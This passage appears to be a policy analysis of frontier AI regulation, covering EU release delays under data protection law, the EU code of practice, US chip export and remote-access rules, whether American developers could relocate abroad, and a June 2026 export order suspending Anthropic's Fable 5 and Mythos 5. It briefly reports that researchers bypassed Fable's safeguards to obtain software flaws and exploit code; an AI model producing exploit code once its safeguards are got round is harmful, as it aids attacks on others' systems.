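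Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models. Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the gap between the EU's 11 percent and Britain's 7 percent cannot come mainly from the wording of the law. GovAI attributes it to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the law applies to language models. If so, a government could reduce delays by answering developers' questions sooner, without lowering the standard.

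Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. Delays rarely affected the most capable model of the day, as ranked by Epoch AI's capabilities index. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European developers could use that model through its API from the start.

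Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It suggests this was because companies had built up their compliance departments and had more reason to sell widely, and because regulators had clarified the law. According to the study, American national security controls, such as the suspension of Anthropic's Fable, may now be the greater barrier to European access.

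### What the count can and cannot detect

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers later. The finding is good evidence that the Act did not cause the earlier delays, but it does little to show what a strictly enforced Act would do.

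The study also did not go through formal peer review, and it excludes Chinese developers, xAI and Europe's own Mistral. Its attributions rest on public sources, often companies' own statements. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that many European policymakers suspected companies of delaying products to make a political point. The companies replied that they were being prudent. Public statements cannot settle that dispute, and a company that wanted looser rules would have a motive to blame regulation for a product that was late for other reasons.

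The method also cannot detect the Brussels effect, in which a European rule changes a product for everyone. It measures how far EU launches lag US launches, so it counts only cases in which developers split their markets. If a developer postponed a launch everywhere to satisfy the EU, or removed a feature from its only version, the dataset would show no delay.

Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, wrote that the rules were stalling AI adoption. GovAI's data don't show this, because they cover model releases, not how many people or businesses used the models. GovAI researcher John Lidiard concluded more narrowly that policymakers should consider delays to model access when designing AI rules.

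Judging by GovAI's count, a training mandate in one market may not change how developers train models elsewhere. The barrier that delayed the most models concerned training, and developers often responded by holding back the product. None of the cases shows a developer retraining its model for the whole world.

### The EU code of practice

The code of practice is the closest the EU has come to telling developers how to manage a frontier model while they build it. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it gain a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it agree to adopt a safety framework, assess risks at points during development and report to the AI Office.

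OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the 26 companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the start of August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, particularly on copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer signed. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

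The code governs models that companies offer in the EU and does not require them to apply it elsewhere, but in practice some of its provisions are hard to confine to the EU. A developer usually assesses a model's dangerous abilities once, before launching it anywhere, so an assessment done for the EU also covers the model Americans use. The copyright chapter calls on signatories to respect website instructions that tell automated crawlers to stay away. If a developer builds one collection of text for one training run, those exclusions affect the model in every country.

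These are the most plausible signs of a Brussels effect on training, but its size is uncertain. The leading signatories already had safety frameworks, and several said they respected such website instructions before the code existed. The EU rule's effect includes only changes the companies would not otherwise have made, and outsiders cannot easily identify those.

In August 2025, OpenAI tried to extend the EU code's influence by urging California's governor to treat developers that had signed it as complying with the state's own requirements. This resembles what Vogel described in the car industry, but OpenAI was also trying to limit what California could demand. SB 53, as passed, gave developers no such credit for signing the code.

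The Act's effects spread to other countries most easily through public documents, because anyone can read the training-data summaries it requires, though their quality has been uneven. By the day enforcement began, researchers in Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and found 20 still missing, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source without saying which version they had used, so readers could not tell which pages the model was trained on.

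### Softer deadlines and American trade pressure

Bradford's conditions cover a regulator and the companies it regulates, but not the companies' home government, which can threaten the regulator. President Trump's administration has done so openly since February 2025, when he signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and rules that the administration considered unfair to American companies.

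In a trade deal that summer, the EU accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports. In a joint statement in August, both sides committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. Within days Trump threatened further tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. In November 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the US trade representative named European firms, including Mistral, that could face restrictions in return.

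The threats mostly targeted the EU's platform laws and digital taxes, but the AI Act was also under pressure. By mid-2025 the Commission was considering pausing its application, which Crum attributes to American pressure and similar demands from European companies and politicians. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late.

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to postpone the duties on listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to a training mandate. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but the EU also had its own reasons.

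A separate proposal would loosen the data protection rules that GovAI identified as the main barrier. According to Markeviciute, it would make training on personal data easier for developers to justify, and the European Parliament was still considering it in July 2026. Meanwhile, the EU was reviewing its copyright rules to protect authors, which could make training harder.

The pressure has also affected governments that might have followed the EU. Britain's Labour government planned a law requiring developers to give their models to the country's AI Security Institute for testing. It repeatedly delayed the bill because it feared a backlash from Washington, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. More than two years after Labour took office, the government had still not introduced the bill.

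If the United States carried out such threats, much of the cost would fall on exporters of cars, steel and machinery, which have no stake in AI.

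## Control through chips and computing power

Frontier training takes thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. A government with power over those companies can attach conditions to the chips that apply even in countries where it has no inspectors. Only the United States has tried this on a large scale. It wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so its rules govern who gets computing power and barely affect how anyone trains a model.

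The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. Its 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, presents control over large clusters of chips as a way to control the spread of the most advanced models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that models improved fairly predictably with the compute and data that went into them. A regulator that tracked those resources could therefore estimate roughly what a company was about to build.

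### Rules that follow the technology

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the American government regulate exports from the United States. It also covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, as long as the item is subject to American jurisdiction.

Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Asia. They fall under American law because of the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made items that are the direct product of American technology, software or equipment. For example, a Norwegian data centre company that buys a chip designed by a Californian company and made in Taiwan would need an American licence to resell it to a buyer in China, even though the chip never enters the United States. American design software or American-designed factory machines can be enough to bring an item under the rule, according to Mondaq's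 *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

The United States has widened the rule in stages. In 2020 it restricted any firm in the world that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2023 it applied the rule to advanced chips going to any company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to that company's foreign subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). In January 2025 it extended the rule for these chips to every destination.

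Foreign companies have a strong reason to obey this rule because they depend on American designs, software and machines. A government relying on market access threatens to withhold customers, but under this rule the United States threatens to withhold those inputs. Few other governments could do the same. Germany could bar a developer from selling to Germans, but it could not attach a safety condition to a chip in a Malaysian data centre.

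### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the framework, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for some countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany and Norway, could mostly order chips without a licence. China and other embargoed countries remained barred from buying them.

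Most of the world fell in between. A customer there could order about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, and BIS would license larger orders up to a cap of roughly 50,000 chips per country for 2025 to 2027. Data centre operators that agreed to strict security measures could get more.

The rule also limited American companies, which makes it the closest American precedent for a rule against relocation. An American cloud company could get a single authorisation to build in most countries if it kept at least half of its advanced computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A developer determined to leave could still have trained in an allied country such as Norway or Japan. BIS did not want to keep all training at home, because it thought American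 developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead.

BIS also put model weights under export control for the first time. The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations on chips subject to American rules, if their developers kept the weights private. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out that the control applied even if foreigners had trained the model entirely outside the United States. On paper, a Chinese company would have needed an American licence to give its own model to another Chinese company in China.

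That is an unusually long reach, but it would have done little for safety. The control applied to transfers of the weights, regardless of what tests the developer had run. Open-weight models were exempt, and BIS placed no new restrictions on access through an API. A developer that trained a model in Malaysia and used it only there, on its own servers, would arguably have exported nothing.

SIA (2025), the trade association of the American chip industry, objected to the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing and country quotas for what it called mainstream computing products, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. BIS had claimed that the rule addressed only the starkest risks. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule therefore shows what American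 law might try to cover, but it is no evidence of whether foreign companies would have complied.

### The November 2026 remote access rule

National Law Review (2025) noted at the time that withdrawing the Diffusion Rule would leave no American export control on renting computing power, and that Chinese companies were already renting chips in Southeast Asia.

BIS closed much of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from Macau or an embargoed country. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary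 also counts.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The threshold is 12 million, so 758 H100s are enough to exceed it. A National Law Review (2026) analysis of the rule gives the same figure for the H100 and 334 for the newer B200.

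The table compares the threshold with the Diffusion Rule's limits and with ByteDance's rented capacity, counting each B200 as 36,000 units.

| Limit or cluster | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access threshold | 12 million | 758 |
| Diffusion Rule, yearly orders per customer without a licence | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| ByteDance in Norway, 2,000 B200s | 72 million | About 4,500 |
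| Diffusion Rule, allocation per country for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 |
| ByteDance's plan in Malaysia, 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | About 82,000 |

The threshold is far below what frontier training needs. Even at their full theoretical speed, 758 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount at which California's law begins to apply, and about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. Real training runs more slowly, so both figures are minimums.

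The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work over a network as a single pool. The rule also covers indirect access. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that it applies when a data centre rents chips to a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese one.

To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a chip seller must collect evidence of how the data centre screens its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide that evidence, BIS presumes that the seller knew. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, much as American customs law does for goods from Xinjiang.

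The rule still applies to chips after delivery. A data centre that later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold must get a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. BIS will judge applications case by case. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as a social media feed, but not data centres run by American companies.

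The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk that buyers will pass them on. It exempts recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the supplier files monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

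### The dispute over the legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act regulates items, and renting out a computer does not obviously transfer one. The customer sends data and gets back a trained model, while the chips stay where they are. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

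BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its authority to cloud services. The House has passed it but the Senate has not, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. WilmerHale treats BIS's support for the bill as a reason to doubt that the agency has authority for every part of the rule, since it seemed to think it needed a new law.

BIS tries to get round the problem in two ways. First, it treats a data centre's switch to a forbidden use as a transfer of the chips within a foreign country, which the statute does cover. Second, it reinterprets a 2023 control on exports "for an entity" based in an embargoed country. BIS now says those words always covered chips sent to a third country if a Chinese company would use more than half of the data centre's computing power. It advises companies that breached this requirement to report themselves.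 The National Law Review analysis is openly sceptical that a ban had existed for three years without companies knowing about it.

The argument about transfers is stronger than the one about the past. Export licences have long restricted what buyers may do with sensitive goods after delivery, so a condition on how a chip is used is fairly ordinary. A duty on the service itself is much harder to fit into the statute. A legal challenge would face procedural obstacles, because the act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules for reviewing agency actions. Companies could still argue that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

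A foreign operator has practical reasons to comply whatever the courts decide, since it needs Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### From denying rivals to regulating everyone

The remote access rule would not stop an American developer from moving its training to Malaysia to escape a safety law at home. The threshold counts only customers from embargoed countries, and the Malaysian licence requirement exempts American recipients. BIS would at least learn from the monthly reports how many chips an American company had sent there.

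The rule does not apply to data centres in the United States. As the National Law Review analysis explains, a chip installed there has never been exported, and the rule's definition of a transfer covers only foreign countries. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Texas without triggering the rule. In January 2024 BIS proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, according to Benesch (2024). That check would not cover American companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

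This system would need several changes to impose a safety duty on every developer. Its rules would have to apply according to the size or purpose of the computing job, regardless of the customer's nationality. For instance, a data centre might need a licence to host any training run above 10^26 operations unless the developer held a certificate from a safety regulator.

Congress would probably have to grant the authority to apply such controls at home. The closest domestic precedent is Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about computing clusters that could exceed 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order required only reporting, and President Trump revoked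 it on his first day back in office.

Some developers own the chips they train on, so a duty on cloud companies would not cover them. The law would have to bind these developers directly or require chip sellers to keep checking customers after the sale, as the remote access rule already does abroad.

Regulators would also need evidence of how the developer trained its model, which chip suppliers and data centres mostly lack. The Diffusion Rule is a partial precedent, since it gave data centres larger chip allocations if they adopted security measures that BIS could verify. Congress or BIS could add safety tests to such conditions, but BIS's staff specialise in licensing goods and would need help to judge the results. BIS planned to consult the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy on the rule's threshold for model weights.

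With these changes, a developer would gain much less by moving abroad. It would face the same condition in Norway as in Indiana, because the chips in the Norwegian data centre would be subject to American law. R, the cost of moving, would then include replacing the chips as well as the site. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, so replacing it could cost more than almost any plausible safety programme, even if another supplier could make enough chips.

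The harder obstacle is political. Worldwide licensing for safety would revive the part of the Diffusion Rule that chip companies opposed and the Trump administration dropped. Allies might also resent an American regulator deciding which of their developers could train frontier models, particularly if it was more lenient with American developers.

A government cannot threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell. If Chinese developers expect a refusal whatever they do, they gain nothing by accepting safety conditions. The United States could offer them licences in return for verified safety work, and the case-by-case review would allow this. But the licences would give a rival more compute, which the controls exist to prevent.

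The US government has also bargained with the controls. In July 2025 it dropped licence requirements on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200, on conditions that include independent laboratory tests of the chips. Developers would have little reason to spend years meeting a safety condition that officials could waive in the next trade negotiation, so Congress would do better to write the condition into statute.

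### Chinese chips and diverted ones

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative for companies that cannot buy American ones. In May 2025 BIS decided that Huawei had developed them in breach of American controls and warned that using them would be a breach too. The warning is unlikely to stop a data centre in Inner Mongolia from using the chips, though it might deter a bank in London.

China's main difficulty is making enough AI chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts see high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as a key obstacle to producing Huawei's Ascend chips. But the report also describes many gaps in the American controls. Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's work on this memory, was not on the American restricted list in September 2025 and could still buy American equipment. The list also omitted some factories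 that experts say made Huawei's chips. Other Chinese firms had time to stockpile machines and chips while BIS prepared its rules.

Analysts disagree about the long-run effect of the controls. Some argue that denying China chips pushes it to build its own industry. Others argue that China will build that industry anyway, and that selling it chips gives it an advantage in the meantime. A worldwide safety condition would add to the incentive to develop alternative chips, because companies in countries that had never been under an embargo would also have a reason to buy them. For now, Chinese supply is too limited to take many customers from Nvidia, so the safety condition would work best in its first years.

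Diversion, in which a buyer passes chips on to someone who could not lawfully buy them, weakens any control on chips. The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Justice Department was still pursuing a criminal investigation in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Nobody has yet proved that Megaspeed diverted chips, but the case shows how long officials can take to trace a shipment, even with the seller's records and the help of the Singapore police.

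BIS is trying to make other governments help enforce its chip controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Commerce could impose import restrictions or other measures on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has opened its own inquiry into whether companies re-exported chips.

Chip diversion would be a smaller problem for a safety duty than for an embargo. Every diverted chip weakens an embargo, but a duty on frontier training fails only if someone gathers enough chips for a frontier run. The leading American developers are also few and well known, and would find it hard to run a gigawatt site on chips missing from official records.

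### What a compute threshold misses

A fixed compute threshold covers fewer models of a given ability as training methods improve. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2029. It would then fall below California's threshold but be just as dangerous.

A compute threshold would still cover the leading companies, which are likely to use the same improvements to build stronger models. It would gradually stop covering companies a few years behind them. That is a problem if the government worries about a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, but less of one if it worries mainly about the newest abilities. Lowering the threshold each year would keep the older abilities covered, but it would also bring in more companies, including many with little money for compliance.

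Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. This does not hide a large company's run, because the sites need fast connections and linked data centres already count together under the remote access rule. Capacity rented from unrelated companies is harder to detect, because each company knows only its own share and the rule does not appear to require anyone to add up the shares. A mandate that relied on cloud companies would probably need a central register of large customers.

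In early 2025, Caputo described a more basic weakness in thresholds based on training operations. Governments had chosen them when developers got most of their gains from pretraining, the main run on a huge body of text. But leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Developers were turning to reasoning models, which gain ability through later training and by using more computing power on each answer.

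The EU's threshold counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and Caputo thought that phrase might have to be read quite broadly to cover what made reasoning models capable. California's law also counts fine-tuning, but it can still miss such models. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on its main training run and 2 × 10^25 on teaching the model to reason, the total of 8 × 10^25 is below California's threshold, although the model might outperform one that used twice as much compute and skipped the second stage. The compute a model uses to answer questions does not count, because it is not training.

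Caputo acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had stalled. Developers have since built much larger data centres, so governments can still use the suppliers of chips and power to control training, even if the number of operations in a single training run has become a poorer guide to danger.

The remote access rule avoids part of this problem by counting how much computing capacity a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it. The main training run, later training and answering questions all use the same chips. But such a threshold cannot distinguish a company training a dangerous model from one serving millions of users. Caputo recommends that governments also monitor data, the compute used to run models, and new algorithms.

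## Control by the developer's home government

A developer's main way to escape a rule on the company itself is to move the company abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so for much of the frontier the question is whether the United States government could and would stop an American developer from relocating.

### Why an American developer probably cannot leave

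The fullest argument that a home government could keep control of its AI developers is *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. It considers a company that wants to escape American control altogether. Opening a head office in Paris and renting servers from Amazon would not be enough, because the US government could still give orders to Amazon. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including the model weights, abroad.

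The chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. Carrying controlled chips out of the United States counts as an export even if the owner stays the same, and the president can change what the regulations cover without asking Congress. Smuggling would not work at this scale. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions out of data centres that officials can easily watch.

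Redwood points to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as the tool for controlling the money. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act lets him freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A company that left its chips behind would still have to sign leases, open bank accounts and buy computing power abroad, and nearly all those deals would be with foreigners.

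The company would also lose its American investors and banks. Any foreign bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to refuse it as well, so it would have trouble even paying salaries. Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Washington could also press chipmakers elsewhere to turn the company away by threatening their access to American tools. Employees could still emigrate with their own savings, but Redwood doubts that they would remember enough to keep up with the rivals they had left behind.

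If the government can keep the chips, weights and money from leaving, R, the cost of moving, approaches the value of the whole company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Redwood concludes that developers can no longer use relocation as leverage against federal regulation. It adds that blocking an exit is legally much easier than nationalising a company, which would need the consent of Congress.

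### Weak points in the argument

The president holds all these powers and can decline to use them. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds, so it might also let a developer leave in return for payment. Redwood answers that chip sales benefit an American company, whereas a developer's departure would benefit almost nobody at home and would be hard to reverse. That argument is persuasive for most presidents, but less so for one who objected to a strict mandate that Congress passed anyway, because he would have to use these powers to protect a law he disliked. Redwood also lists political persecution among the reasons a company might want to leave, and an administration could abuse the same powers to stop a company it was persecuting from leaving.

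The scope of the emergency law has become less certain. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that the act's list of presidential powers over imports and exports does not mention tariffs. The list does include blocking and prohibiting, which Redwood relies on. Redwood argues that the ruling does not apply to these powers because a tariff is a tax.

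The Chief Justice's reasoning could still count against using IEEPA to stop a developer from relocating. He and two other justices applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before reading a general statute to give the executive a momentous power. They also gave weight to the fact that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs before. No president appears to have used it to keep an American company from emigrating, either. Mondaq's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* notes that challengers can now make the same argument against sanctions and export restrictions. But only three justices joined that part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts.

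IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that a model and its outputs arguably qualify. If courts agreed, the government would have to rely on export law to keep the weights in the country. No general export control on weights is in force, since the administration never enforced the one in the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials would therefore have to notice a planned transfer and act before the weights left.

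Redwood's argument is strongest against a sudden departure. Redwood compares this to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects front-page coverage and an immediate response from the White House. A careful company would avoid that reaction by moving gradually. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power in the United States, builds nothing more there, and doubles its total every year by building abroad. After three years it has 800 units, 700 of them abroad, without having moved any chips out of American data centres. Each new site would look like ordinary expansion. The Diffusion Rule's limits on building abroad no longer apply, and the remote access rule is aimed at Chinese customers.

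Redwood expects that even a gradual move would provoke a backlash, and that the company would still need American banks. A mandate would also still bind the company while its headquarters stayed in California. The danger comes when the company announces that it is moving its headquarters, because by then little of value remains in the United States for the government to hold on to.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

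In June 2026 the government used export law against a developer that was not trying to leave the country. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable or Mythos without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real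 time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) says that only users outside the United States lost access, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes clear that all customers did.

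Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a section of the export regulations that lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. A Mayer Brown analysis on Mondaq (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply these provisions to every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose.

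Critics also doubt that using a model remotely is an export. When someone in Toronto types a question and reads the answer, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving him the compiled version does not, even though a patient engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. The government could reply that foreign laboratories distil American models, but the essay argues that distillation is also a laborious way of recovering technology that nobody handed over.

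Accounts of what prompted the order differ. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. The Mayer Brown analysis, relying on press reports, describes a more serious bypass that gave access to Mythos's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws. The government has not published its evidence, so the most detailed account comes from Anthropic, which has the most reason to play the problem down.

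It is also unclear how much warning Anthropic had. The Harvard Law Review describes a secret letter that came without warning. But Bove, citing Politico, says chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before 12 June, the company knew officials were worried, even if it did not expect the letter.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. According to Bove, the list had over 100 American companies and agencies on it. The letter came two weeks after the first, not one week as Mayer Brown reports. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

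| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public worldwide | Selected partners only |
| Night of 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Licence requirement lifted for listed organisations |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back for a set of American organisations, with talks continuing about the other partners |

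The reversal of the export controls was legally complete, although S&P Global (2026) calls it partial. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as writing that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Access to Mythos 5 was still limited, and Anthropic was widening it in consultation with the government.

Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless requests more often. It promised officials computing power for government research, staff to work alongside government testers, and earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

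### What the government could and could not do

If the developer obeys, a home government can stop it within hours from supplying a model abroad, without blocking websites or inspecting customers. Anthropic obeyed Lutnick's order at once, although it called the order a misunderstanding and several lawyers thought its legal basis was weak. Because Anthropic had switched the models off, users could not get round the order with a VPN, as Italians could with the ChatGPT block.

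But Lutnick did not apply a safety standard. His letter did not explain what Anthropic had done wrong or what would satisfy him. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked him which criteria and evidence he had used, and whether he had tested other developers' models the same way. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) lists their twelve questions, including who would decide whether to restore access. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the withdrawal a week later probably left the court with nothing to decide.

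Export law is also a poor basis for a training mandate. It controls transfers to foreigners, so Lutnick's order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using Mythos 5 in-house, or the company from training a more powerful successor. Two of the four House members soon introduced firmer measures. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would allow emergency orders. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican colleague, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

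Until such a law passes, the threat of another letter gives developers a good reason to join a voluntary scheme. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company take part, he replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

### Countries that host no frontier developer

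Most countries can decide whether to let a model in, but they cannot make a developer keep supplying one, and they had little say in June 2026.

The G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were off. Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reports that President Emmanuel Macron said it was in Washington's interest to widen access, because nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment. According to Newsday (2026), he welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", and promised more money for French AI. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give allied countries or companies access.

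Macron's argument used market access as leverage over the US government. If foreign customers stop trusting American models, American companies lose revenue, which should concern Washington. The threat would take time to have an effect, since customers need an alternative before they can leave. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told the summit that democracies should also aim to produce the second most capable AI, meaning that the alternative should not be Chinese. Lutnick attributed the lifting of the controls to a new assessment of the risks, and the organisations he exempted first were American.

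Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner suggesting that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". According to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, he offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not explain how this could be done and admitted that people would be sceptical. The Next Web notes that he might have meant a subsidiary, a data arrangement or a shareholding.

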